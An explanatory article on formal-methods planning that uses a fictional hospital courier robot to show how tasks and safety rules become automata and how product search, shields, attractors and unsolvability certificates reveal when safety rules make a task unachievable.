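# Detecting when a safety constraint makes a task unachievable, and choosing how to respond

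## Tasks and learned safety rules as automata

A safety constraint makes a task unachievable when every way of completing the task in the agent's environment would break the constraint. This problem is studied in robot planning and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical models to specify what a system should do and prove that it does it. The problem tends to arise when a robot or software agent carries a rule from earlier work into a new job or building. The new setting may have no route to the goal that respects the rule, even though the original setting did. The agent can then refuse the task, ask a person to decide, revise its belief about what the rule is, or compute the plan that breaks the rules least.

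An agent must detect a conflict between its task and its safety rules before it can respond to it. It can do so reliably only if the world, the task and the rules share a form that a computer can search. Finite automata, which are small machines that read a sequence of events and keep a limited memory of it, provide that form.

### The world as a labelled map

The running example is a hospital courier, a fictional delivery robot. The probabilities and payoffs in later calculations are also invented for illustration. The courier's task is to visit the isolation ward and then the laboratory. It trained in the old building, which has seven rooms and eight two-way doors.

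| Room | Label | Doors to |
|---|---|---|
| D, dock | none | I |
| I, isolation ward | ward | D, W, K1, B |
| W, wash station | wash | I, L |
| K1, clean corridor | clean | I, K2 |
| K2, clean corridor | clean | K1, L |
| B, lobby | lobby | I, L |
| L, laboratory | lab | W, K2, B |

This is a *transition system*, a finite map of the world made up of states, the moves between them, and labels for what is true in each state. The courier's states are the rooms. It starts at D and can move through each door in either direction. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) build labels from atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements that cannot be broken into simpler ones. A state can have several labels. In their example floor plan, a robot starts at a spot where "lab", "charger" and "wifi" are all true. Each of the courier's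 rooms has at most one label.

As an agent moves, it produces a *trace*, the sequence of labels of the states it passes through. The route D, I, W, L gives the trace "nothing, ward, wash, lab". Tumova and colleagues note that an agent can add an entry at every cell of the map, at fixed time intervals, or only when some proposition changes. The courier adds an entry for every room it enters, so a walk through K1 and K2 puts "clean" into the trace twice. The choice of convention does not affect whether that walk breaks a rule, but it would affect a count of how often.

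### Turning the task and the rules into automata

Arriving at the laboratory completes the courier's task only if the courier has already been to the ward. The map alone cannot express this condition because it doesn't keep track of past visits. A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, can do so with a fixed amount of memory. It consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of input symbols (here, labels), a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ. The automaton is deterministic because δ gives exactly one next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and symbol σ. It reads a trace symbol by symbol and accepts the trace if it is in a state in F after the last symbol.

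The courier works under two rules. Rule A, which it learned in the old building, forbids it from entering any clean area after the ward until it has washed. Only K1 and K2 are labelled "clean", so the courier can enter the laboratory, L, unwashed under Rule A. Rule B, which the hospital gave it directly, forbids it from ever entering the lobby. The task and the two rules each become an automaton.

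| Automaton | State | Meaning | Changes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | t0 | ward not yet visited | ward → t1 |
| Task | t1 | ward visited, laboratory still to come | lab → t2 |
| Task | t2 | task complete | nothing |
| Rule A | a0 | no contamination | ward → a1 |
| Rule A | a1 | contaminated | wash → a0; clean → a× |
| Rule A | a× | Rule A broken | nothing |
| Rule B | b0 | lobby never entered | lobby → b× |
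| Rule B | b× | Rule B broken | nothing |

Any other label leaves the state unchanged. The task automaton accepts only in t2, and the rule automata accept in every state except a× and b×.

Engineers often write such requirements as formulas and let software translate them. The usual language is linear temporal logic, in which F means "eventually" and G means "always". The courier's task is F(ward ∧ F lab), and Rule B is G ¬lobby. The order of the symbols matters. In the survey by Tumova and colleagues, one formula that they explain as an instruction to avoid an epoxy floor contains ¬G epoxy, which only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy at all times.

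Rule A is easier to state with operators that refer to earlier steps. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses such operators for a very similar rule about a wet robot. If H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since", Rule A is H((clean ∧ P ward) ⇒ (¬ward S wash)). Whenever the courier is in a clean area and has ever been in the ward, it must have washed and must not have returned to the ward since.

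Both rules are *safety rules*, which means that once the courier has broken one, nothing it does later can undo the violation. For example, a courier that walks contaminated through the clean corridor has broken Rule A even if it washes afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violating trace has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also a violation. This is why no transition leads out of a× or b× in the automata.

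The task has no such point of no return, because however long the courier delays, it might still visit the ward and then the laboratory. Requirements that no finite trace can refute are called liveness properties. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that should eventually reach its destination. An agent therefore cannot tell from its own trace that a task is impossible, so it has to reason about the map.

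### Building the product

The *product* is the graph that makes this reasoning possible. Each state combines a world state, a task-automaton state and the states of the rule automata. For example, the courier's four-part state (D, t0, a0, b0) means that it is at the dock, has not done any of the task and has not broken a rule.

Each move in the product combines a move on the map with the automaton transitions it causes. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, state the rule for a map and a single automaton. An edge leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if some action takes the world from s to s′ and q′ = δ(q, label of s′). Because the automaton reads only the labels of states the agent enters, it would miss the starting state's label, so they add an artificial state before the starting state. The courier example doesn't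 need one because its starting state, the dock, has no label.

The courier first moves through the dock's only door into I, whose label is "ward". That label moves the task automaton from t0 to t1 and Rule A's automaton from a0 to a1, while Rule B's automaton stays in b0. The courier is now in (I, t1, a1, b0), with four doors to choose from.

| Move | Label read | New product state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
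| I to D | none | (D, t1, a1, b0) | still contaminated |
| I to W | wash | (W, t1, a0, b0) | contamination cleared |
| I to K1 | clean | (K1, t1, a×, b0) | Rule A broken |
| I to B | lobby | (B, t1, a1, b×) | Rule B broken |

Going through the door from the wash station to the laboratory leads to the state (L, t2, a0, b0). The task automaton accepts and neither rule automaton has reached its broken state, so D, I, W, L is a correct plan for the old building. Washing helps only because W has its own door to L. If the courier had gone back through the ward towards K1, the Rule A automaton would have returned to a1 on the way.

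The same room can appear in the product several times with different consequences. For example, entering K1 is harmless in state a0 but a violation in a1. Planners can then treat the whole problem as reaching certain nodes in a graph. *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration* (2026) describes a method for robots that have to plan while parts of the map are still unknown. The robot satisfies its specification when it reaches an accepting product state and violates it when it enters a "trash" state.

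The main drawback of the product is its size. The courier's product has at most 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 states, and one more rule with three states would raise the limit to 378. Maps of realistic size contribute far more states than the automata do. In one test by Watanabe and colleagues, an underwater vehicle had to catch a moving school of fish and find a shipwreck. The automaton had four states, the model of the vehicle and its surroundings had 5,328, and their product had 15,626 states and 585,721 edges. An ordinary laptop built the product in about 19 seconds, but computing the best strategies on it took far longer.

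### Why a learned rule can join a new task without retraining

The construction does not depend on where an automaton came from. Rule A's automaton uses the labels "ward", "wash" and "clean", and contains no rooms, doors or destinations. If the courier is given another errand, or another building with the same labels, the automaton can be reused unchanged in the new product.

Other ways of storing what an agent has learned do not have this property. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared rules with reward functions, which assign numbers to situations and leave the agent to maximise the total. They derived a reward function from demonstrations in a small grid where a robot should recharge and avoid lava. It produced the right behaviour in the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest total ran through the lava, because the reward values were balanced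 only for the original layout.

They then gave a robot that already had the instruction "recharge and avoid lava" five demonstrations of another requirement, that if it has been in water, it must dry off before recharging. Their algorithm searched 930 candidate specifications in about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule, which they could join to the existing instruction with a logical "and".

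That "and" means intersection, so a trace satisfies the joint requirement exactly when both automata accept it. Adding a rule can therefore remove traces but never add them, and it may leave none. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that some controllable trajectories in their grid satisfied the joint requirement, but another grid might have had none.

Later work has found more economical ways to obtain such automata. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, combine demonstrations with questions to a language model. Their learner finds two of the smallest automata that fit the examples so far, picks a sequence of events on which the two disagree, and asks the model whether that sequence is acceptable. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the learner disregards "unsure". A further procedure examines the demonstrations. In one of them wind pushes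 the robot into water and it detours over a drying tile before recharging. The detour would be odd unless some rule forbade recharging while wet, so the procedure marks the direct path as a bad example and the cycle repeats. Of the automata found along the way, the method keeps the one with the lowest value of

−log Pr(demonstration | policy for D) + λ · size(D),

where D is the candidate automaton and λ sets the price of complexity. A good candidate is small and makes the demonstrator's behaviour unsurprising.

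The experiments used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model far weaker than current ones. Without questioning the model, the learner failed to match the true automaton's score before reaching its limit on rounds. With questions, many runs recovered the true automaton. Others ended with variants that were almost indistinguishable from it in that grid but may behave differently elsewhere, which is one reason a learned rule can be wrong.

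Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for automata because people can add further rules afterwards "without needing to retrain". A vehicle might learn one requirement in one environment and a second elsewhere, and its operator could then add a regulator's ban on speeding near children. Their experiments test the learning but not this kind of combination, which hardly needs an experiment. DFAs are closed under conjunction, meaning that for any two DFAs there is a third that accepts exactly the traces both accept.

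Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) rely on the same fact in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* when they teach a robot the drying rule through human feedback. People are rather unreliable at judging whether a whole sequence of behaviour is acceptable, but better at saying which of two sequences they prefer. The method uses both kinds of question and assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. A related method, in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023), is guaranteed to terminate and find the right automaton, provided a teacher can also check its proposals.

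Watanabe and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of reuse, though in their work the safety rule is given and the task is learned. From 1,000 sample traces, their algorithm learned that an underwater vehicle should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, and should avoid coral. The learned automaton had the same structure as the true one, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. They then moved the fish to a spot on the way to the wreck. Using the same automaton, the planner produced a new route that reached the fish first and then the wreck, which still completes the task correctly. In a second problem, where a robot had to reach a charging station and not charge while wet, a learned automaton also yielded correct plans on different maps and for a robot that could move only diagonally.

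These results support the transfer of automata in general, though none of the changed maps made the task impossible. They also show that joining automata after learning can distort their probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues compared two ways of imposing the safety rule on the charging task: intersecting it with the finished automaton, and enforcing it throughout learning. Both gave safe results, but intersection removed some transitions and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, and its average error in those probabilities was about twenty times larger. The courier's automata don't have this problem because they have no probabilities and record only whether a trace is acceptable.

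### What a shield does with a rule

A *shield* blocks every action that would break a safety rule or make breaking it unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced it into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and would otherwise try forbidden actions. They build it from the product of the rule automaton and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

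Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the permitted actions by working backwards from the set of states in which a rule is already broken. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into that set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield keeps the agent out of the resulting set.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why a shield must look more than one step ahead. The level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the level could reach 100 before the valve may close. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres.

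The courier's case is simpler, because it can always turn round. In (I, t1, a1, b0) the shield leaves the moves to D and W and removes only those to K1 and B, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. A clean room without its label would therefore get no protection. The shield also does not ensure that the courier completes its task. A courier that shuttles forever between the dock and the ward obeys both rules but never reaches the laboratory.

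### The new building

The hospital now moves the courier to a new building that has no wash station, so room W and the doors I-W and W-L are gone. The other six rooms keep their labels, and the remaining doors are D-I, I-K1, K1-K2, K2-L, I-B and B-L. The courier must still visit I and then L, and Rules A and B still apply, but every route that satisfied both rules went through W.

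## What it means for a rule to make a task unachievable

The new building still has two ways from the ward to the laboratory. The route D, I, K1, K2, L takes a contaminated courier through the clean corridor, which breaks Rule A. The route D, I, B, L crosses the lobby, which breaks Rule B. Every longer route also breaks a rule. The dock's only door leads into the ward, so the courier is contaminated from its first move and can never wash. The laboratory's only doors lead to K2 and B, and the courier cannot enter either without breaking a rule.

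A task is *blocked* if the agent can complete it in the world as modelled, but not without breaking a rule. To put this exactly, let Traces(M) be the set of finite traces that the world M allows from the starting state. Let Acc(T) be the set of traces that the task automaton accepts, and Acc(R₁), …, Acc(Rₙ) the sets that the n rule automata accept. The task is blocked when both of these hold:

Traces(M) ∩ Acc(T) ≠ ∅

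Traces(M) ∩ Acc(T) ∩ Acc(R₁) ∩ … ∩ Acc(Rₙ) = ∅

The first condition means that some trace completes the task, and the second means that no such trace keeps every rule. For the courier, the trace "nothing, ward, lobby, lab" establishes the first condition, and the argument about the laboratory's doors establishes the second. In larger buildings, a search of the product can check both.

The verdict depends on the accuracy of the map, since a door missing from it can make an achievable task look blocked. It also covers the courier's behaviour only until the task is complete. If it matters how the courier leaves the laboratory afterwards, the hospital has to include the return to the dock in the task.

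### Five conditions that resemble a blocked task

Several other conditions also end without a delivery, but they have different remedies.

| Condition | What is true | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | No trace of this world completes the task, even without rules | Builders wall up both doors of the laboratory |
| Contradiction | No trace in any world completes the task and keeps the rules | A new rule forbids the courier from ever entering the ward |
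| Deadlock | Every action open to the agent breaks a rule | The dock door locks behind the courier in the ward, and the courier may not stand still |
| Lost goal | The agent can obey the rules for ever, but cannot complete the task from where it is | The courier has slid down a chute into a basement with no way up |
| Spoiled task | The agent could have completed the task, but an earlier move closed the last permitted route | In the old building, the door from the ward to the wash station opens only once, and the courier goes through it and turns back |

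A physically impossible task fails the first condition of the definition, so relaxing the rules would not make it achievable. A contradiction between the task and the rules is harder to separate from a blocked task, because it meets both conditions in any building where the task is physically possible. We can tell them apart by ignoring the map and checking whether the task and the rules have an accepted trace in common. If they have none, no building makes the task achievable under the rules, and somebody has to change the task or a rule. The courier's requirements have one, since "nothing, ward, wash, lab" completes the task and keeps both rules, but the new building cannot produce that trace.

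Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, call a specification *unsatisfiable* if the robot cannot achieve it in any environment. They treat the fixed floor plan as part of the specification, so the term covers both contradictions and blocked tasks. One of their robots must start in the kitchen and also avoid the kitchen, which is a contradiction. Another must keep visiting a room that it can reach only through a hallway it must avoid, which is a blocked task.

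A mine pump, a standard test problem, shows how a deadlock arises. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller with two rules. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when methane is present because of the risk of an explosion. If high water and methane occur together, the controller breaks a rule whether the pump is on or off. A task can also be unachievable when the controller always has an action that breaks no rule.

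Whether a goal is lost depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. The task is blocked if the goal is lost at the start and only because of the rules. If the goal was attainable at the start but is lost now, an earlier move may have spoiled the task, and the agent could succeed next time by choosing differently.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give an example from business software. A customer who pays for a registration must eventually get a ticket, but nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. A customer pays and then cancels. The cancellation breaks neither rule, and the monitors that track each rule separately do not change state. The monitor for all the rules together switches to "permanently violated", because the customer must still get a ticket but is no longer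 allowed to.

### Why a shield raises no alarm

A shield built for the new map permits only the moves between the dock and the ward, which the courier can repeat forever. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave the agent at least one action, so the agent never deadlocks. This is normally an advantage, but it means that an engineer cannot detect an unachievable task by checking for an empty list of permitted actions.

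The courier's behaviour doesn't reveal the problem either. A courier that shuttled the same way in the old building would produce the same trace, "nothing, ward, nothing, ward", even though it could finish the task at any time by going through W.

Supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that designs automata to restrict what machines do, describes this difference with the term *nonblocking*. A controlled system is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state, such as a completed task, from every state it can get into (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020, *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*). A nonblocking system may still loop endlessly, as long as it can always leave the loop and reach a marked state (*A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder*, 2011). The shielded courier is therefore nonblocking in the old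 building, even if it wastes time, but not in the new one.

One remedy is to include the goal when building the shield, as Georgescu and colleagues do. Their shield also removes actions that could trap the agent in a loop that never reaches a goal. They can build such a shield only if the specification is achievable. In the courier's case, the attempt to build one would fail before the courier left the dock, and that failure could warn that the task is unachievable.

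The remedy has two limits. The shield keeps the goal attainable but does not make the agent pursue it. The alarm also depends on an up-to-date model, and would not go off if the model still contained W. Georgescu and colleagues warn that a shield based on outdated assumptions about its environment may block useful behaviour, and that engineers will struggle to find out why if nobody has written those assumptions down.

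### Which rule is responsible

It would be natural to report that the learned rule, Rule A, blocks the courier's task. However, neither rule does so alone.

| Rules in force | Shortest route that completes the task and keeps them |
|---|---|
| Neither | D, I, B, L |
| Rule A only | D, I, B, L |
| Rule B only | D, I, K1, K2, L |
| Rules A and B | none |

Rule A and Rule B each block the task only while the other is in force. Together they form a blocking core, a set of rules that blocks the task but would no longer block it if any one rule were removed. Rule A is more likely to be wrong because the courier inferred it from experience. That may be a good reason to examine it first, but it does not make Rule A more responsible for the conflict than Rule B.

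Which rules make the task unachievable also depends on the building's layout. If the lobby had no door to the laboratory, Rule A would block the task by itself, and Rule B would make no difference.

Singapore's official driving handbooks advise drivers to keep a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and prohibit crossing a solid double white line (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*). On a road with such a line, an autonomous car cannot pass a badly parked vehicle without breaking one of these rules, unless the lane is wide enough for both vehicles and the gap. Each rule is reasonable alone, and on most roads a car can follow both.

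Checking requirements one at a time will miss conflicts like these. De Giacomo and colleagues define two constraints as conflicting when every possible continuation violates at least one of them, although neither is permanently violated by itself. They note that the idea extends to larger groups, and the courier's case requires that extension. In the new building, the courier can satisfy the task and Rule A, the task and Rule B, or both rules without the task, but not all three together. Checking every pair would therefore miss the conflict too.

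Engineers who design supervisors face the same difficulty when they derive a separate supervisor for each requirement, as they often do to save computation. Goorden and colleagues explain that each supervisor can be nonblocking while the combination is not, so the engineers also need to check the whole set. If that check fails, they can sometimes add a coordinator that keeps the system out of states where it would get stuck. A coordinator would not help the courier, because it can only forbid more actions and the courier already has no permitted route.

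### Three strengths of "achievable"

The definition of a blocked task uses the weakest sense of "achievable", which requires only that some permitted route exists. That is enough when only the agent's own choices affect the outcome. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call such a system closed, and planning in it means finding one suitable path. When chance or other agents also affect the outcome, a suitable path may exist, but the agent cannot be sure of following it.

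Suppose the new building does have a wash station, with the same doors as the old building. But with probability 0.2, the door from the ward to W is permanently locked, and the courier can find out only by trying it. The task is now achievable in one sense but not in another.

The task is achievable in the weakest sense because the route D, I, W, L completes it and follows both rules.

Under a stricter standard, a task is achievable only if the agent has a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. The courier has no such strategy, because a locked door would block the only permitted route. Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification *unrealizable* if some environment that fits the stated assumptions can prevent the robot from achieving it. In one of their examples, the environment closes a door and cuts the robot off from part of its workspace.

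Whether a specification is realizable can depend on a single assumption. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car may stop and stay in the cell where their paths cross, the autonomous car has no guaranteed strategy. If the designers assume the oncoming car will always drive on eventually, waiting for it to pass is a guaranteed strategy.

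The remaining standard is that the best available probability of success is high enough. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write P\*(s) for the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy. They call s a dead end if P\*(s) = 0. If the courier considers only policies that keep both rules, its probability of success from the dock is

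P\* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

No permitted policy gives the courier more than a 0.8 probability of success, because every permitted route uses the uncertain door. Without the rules, the courier could succeed with probability 1. The task would count as achievable if the hospital required a probability of at least 0.75, but not if it required 0.9.

The right threshold depends on how bad failure would be. Kolobov and colleagues contrast a traveller who might miss a concert with climbers on Mount Everest. The traveller loses at most the price of the ticket and may sensibly accept a cheap flight with a risky connection. The climbers should first maximize their chance of success and only then consider expense. If the courier finds the door locked, it can return to the dock without breaking a rule, so failure would mean a missed delivery without compromising safety.

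*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) classifies the agent's position at each point as winning if some strategy guarantees the goal from there, pending if success is possible but depends on the environment, and losing if success is impossible. The courier's position is pending at the dock. When it tries the door, its position becomes winning if the door opens and losing if the door is locked. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008), for example, uses "losing" more broadly, for every state without a guaranteed win. That would include the dock, despite the courier's 80% chance of success.

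It matters that the lock is permanent. If the door instead stuck with probability 0.2 on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.008, and a courier that kept trying would succeed with probability 1. Planning researchers call this a *strong cyclic* solution, in which the agent may have to repeat an action but success always remains possible. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) proves that when the goal is to reach a certain state, strong cyclic solutions are the only level between plans that might succeed and plans that must.

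| Building | Some route keeps both rules | Some strategy succeeds whatever happens | Best probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old building | yes | yes | 1 |
| New building without W | no | no | 0 |
| New building, door to W permanently locked with probability 0.2 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| New building, door to W sticks with probability 0.2 per attempt | yes | no | 1 |

Strong cyclic planning assumes fairness, which *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) defines as the condition that no possible outcome of an action can be skipped for ever. A permanently locked door violates this assumption. If engineers modelled it as a door that sticks, the planner would wrongly treat success as certain, and the courier might keep trying the handle indefinitely. They can avoid this by making the lock part of the world state, so that chance decides once whether the door is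 locked and every later attempt has the same result.

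## Searching the product for an open route

The argument about the laboratory's doors is easy to make for six rooms, but a hospital has thousands, so a computer has to search the product. It looks for a path from the start to a state where the task is complete, without passing through any state where the agent has broken a rule.

### Forward search

The simplest procedure has four steps.

1. Delete every product state in which a rule automaton is in its broken state, together with the moves into it.
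2. Mark the starting state as reached.
3. From each reached state, follow every remaining move and mark the state it leads to. Continue until no new states turn up.
4. If the task automaton accepts in some reached state, trace the moves back to the start to get a plan. Otherwise, report that no permitted route exists.

The new building's product has at most 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 states. The first step leaves 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36 of them, which combine the 6 rooms, the 3 task states, states a0 and a1 of Rule A's automaton, and state b0 of Rule B's. The search then runs as follows.

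| Reached state | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (D, t0, a0, b0) | to I | (I, t1, a1, b0), new |
| (I, t1, a1, b0) | to D | (D, t1, a1, b0), new |
| (I, t1, a1, b0) | to K1 | deleted, breaks Rule A |
| (I, t1, a1, b0) | to B | deleted, breaks Rule B |
| (D, t1, a1, b0) | to I | (I, t1, a1, b0), already reached |

The courier can reach only 3 of the 36 states, and the task automaton accepts in none of them.

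This search would also fail if the laboratory had no entrance. To test whether the rules are the cause, the computer repeats the search without them, on the 18 combinations of rooms and task states. It now reaches (L, t2) in three moves, by the route D, I, B, L, so the task is physically possible and the rules block it.

A similar search on the automata, without the map, tests whether the requirements contradict each other, but requirements can pass this test and still be unachievable. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) describes a robot that moves two objects between three locations. It must put object 2 in location 3 after object 1 is there, and must keep object 1 out of location 3 until object 2 arrives. A trace can satisfy both requirements if the two objects arrive at the same moment. But the robot can move only one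 object at a time, so it can't produce that trace.

### Backward search

Forward search answers the question for one starting state. A backward search answers it for all of them at once. Let S be the product states that remain after the deletion, F the ones in which the task automaton accepts, and Pre(X) the set of states in S with at least one move into X. The computer calculates

X₀ = F

Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ ∪ Pre(Xᵢ)

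until a round adds nothing. This must happen eventually, because the sets never shrink and S is finite. The result is a *fixed point*, a set that another round would leave unchanged. It contains exactly the states from which the agent can still complete the task without breaking a rule.

For the courier, X₀ has 12 states, one for each combination of the six rooms with a0 and a1. The next three rounds add four states, two states and one state, and the fourth adds none. The fixed point has 19 states, and the courier's starting state is not among them.

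The courier can never enter some of these 19 states. In (K2, t1, a0), for example, it has been to the ward but is not contaminated, which is impossible in a building with nowhere to wash. The work on such states is wasted if the hospital only wants a verdict, but the hospital can also use them to see what kind of help would be enough. The state (I, t1, a0) is also in the fixed point, so if a nurse disinfected the courier in the ward, and Rule A counted this as washing, the courier could walk through the clean corridor and deliver.

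The agent can no longer reach the goal from any of the 17 states outside the fixed point. If it stores a list of these states, it can recognise that the task has become unachievable as soon as it enters one.

### A proof of blockage that others can check

Anyone can check a plan by following it, but a report that no plan exists is harder to verify. According to Kim and colleagues, the planning methods of the time simply returned that the specification was not satisfiable, with no other feedback. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that such a report may also be wrong because of software bugs, hardware faults or malice. They propose that the planner should output a certificate, which a separate and simpler program can check. The certificate is a set C of states with three properties:

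1. C contains the starting state.
2. C contains no state in which the task is complete.
3. No permitted move leads out of C.

An agent that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it can never complete the task. Eriksson and colleagues prove that a certificate exists exactly when the task is unsolvable. When a forward search fails, the states it has reached always form such a certificate.

The courier's certificate is its three reached states, and a checker has to examine only the five moves in the table. The hospital can combine it with the route D, I, B, L, which proves the task is possible without the rules. Together they prove that the rules block the task in the building as modelled.

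A certificate may also contain states that the agent cannot reach, which is useful when the larger set has a shorter description. For instance, "the courier has not completed the task, and is either at the dock or contaminated in the ward" covers six product states and has all three properties. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, a box against an outer wall can never leave that wall. If the box's target is not along that wall, the set of all positions with the box at that wall is a certificate.

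Producing and checking certificates takes extra time and memory. In tests reported in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018), one version of a planner found 212 tasks unsolvable. With the same limits of 30 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory, it produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checker confirmed 123 within four hours each. Another version found 223 tasks unsolvable, and the checker confirmed 155 certificates. All the failures were due to limited resources, and the checker found no invalid certificates.

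Researchers have since extended the idea. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, pair states with the cost of reaching them. Their certificates can prove that no plan costs less than a given amount, and an existing proof checker can do most of the verification. If the cost measures rule violations, such a certificate could prove that no other plan breaks the rules less. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) deals with actions that take time. It proves that every plan corresponds to a goal-reaching run of a network of automata, so if no such run exists, there is no plan.

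### Adversaries, chance and endless tasks

The searches so far assume that the agent alone decides what happens. Suppose instead that the building has a wash station with its old doors, but that somebody may have locked the door from the ward to W. The backward search must now distinguish states where the agent chooses the next move from states where the environment does. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), a thesis on algorithms for verification, gives the standard formula:

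A₀ = F

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {agent states with at least one move into Aᵢ} ∪ {environment states with every move into Aᵢ}

The fixed point is the *attractor* of F, the set of states from which the agent can reach the goal whatever the environment does. For the courier, the attractor contains the state where it has reached the wash station. It does not contain the environment's state at the door, because one of the two outcomes leaves the courier in the ward with no permitted route. The ward and the dock are therefore outside the attractor too, so the courier has no guaranteed strategy. The states outside the attractor are a certificate of this, because the environment can keep the agent among them forever.

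If the environment can push the agent into a violation, deleting the violating state would also delete the environment's move into it, making the environment look safe. Engineers should therefore keep violating states in the graph as dead ends that never count as success.

When actions have random outcomes, the model is a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several states with known probabilities. After a shield has removed the forbidden actions, the computer can check whether the chance of success is zero by treating every possible outcome as an ordinary move and searching forward. The exact probabilities do not affect this answer. A courier has some chance of success whether the probability of facing a permanently locked door is 0.2 or 0.3.

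A threshold is different. If the hospital requires a 0.75 probability of success, the first courier meets the requirement with 0.8 and the second misses it with 0.7, although their graphs are identical. The computer has to solve the equation

P\*(s) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′)

where the maximum is over the permitted actions a, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and P\* is 1 in accepting states and 0 in states that cannot reach one. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, name linear programming and value iteration as the usual methods for computing such probabilities. Value iteration starts with estimates of 0 outside the accepting states and applies the equation again and again.

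Value iteration can approach a probability of 1 without reaching it. If the door sticks with probability 0.2 on each attempt, then once the value at the wash station has reached 1, successive estimates for the courier in the ward are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. Whether the probability is exactly 1 again depends on the graph, and separate algorithms can check this without rounding.

Some tasks never end, as when the hospital wants the courier to keep carrying samples from the ward to the laboratory. Engineers describe such tasks with *Büchi automata*, which accept an infinite trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Since the product is finite, the task has a permitted route exactly when the agent can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state.

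In the old building, the courier could repeat the loop I, W, L, W, I indefinitely. If the laboratory's doors locked behind the courier, it could still complete its original task but not the endless one.

### What the search costs

*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* gives running times for most of these problems. In the table, n is the number of product states and m the number of moves between them.

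| Setting | What the computer looks for | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Path to an accepting state | proportional to m |
| Agent acts alone, endless task | Reachable cycle through an accepting state | proportional to m |
| Adversarial environment | Starting state in the attractor | proportional to m |
| Adversarial environment, endless task | Strategy that keeps returning to accepting states | at most proportional to n² |
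| Chance, probability above 0 | Path to an accepting state | proportional to m |
| Chance, probability exactly 1 | Policy that succeeds with certainty | almost proportional to m |
| Chance, other threshold | Solution of the equation for P\* | depends on the numerical method |

The search itself is therefore fast, and the difficulty is the size of the product. Each rule multiplies the number of remaining states by the number of unbroken states in its automaton. Rule B, like any rule that only forbids a place, has one unbroken state, so it adds nothing. Rule A has two because its automaton tracks whether the courier is contaminated. Ten more rules like Rule A would raise the limit from 36 states to 36,864, and twenty would raise it to about 38 million.

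A program can avoid building most of these states by generating each one only when the search reaches it. For the courier, it would generate only 3 of the 36 states. This helps least when the task is blocked, because the search can stop as soon as it finds a route but must examine every state the agent can reach to prove that there is none.

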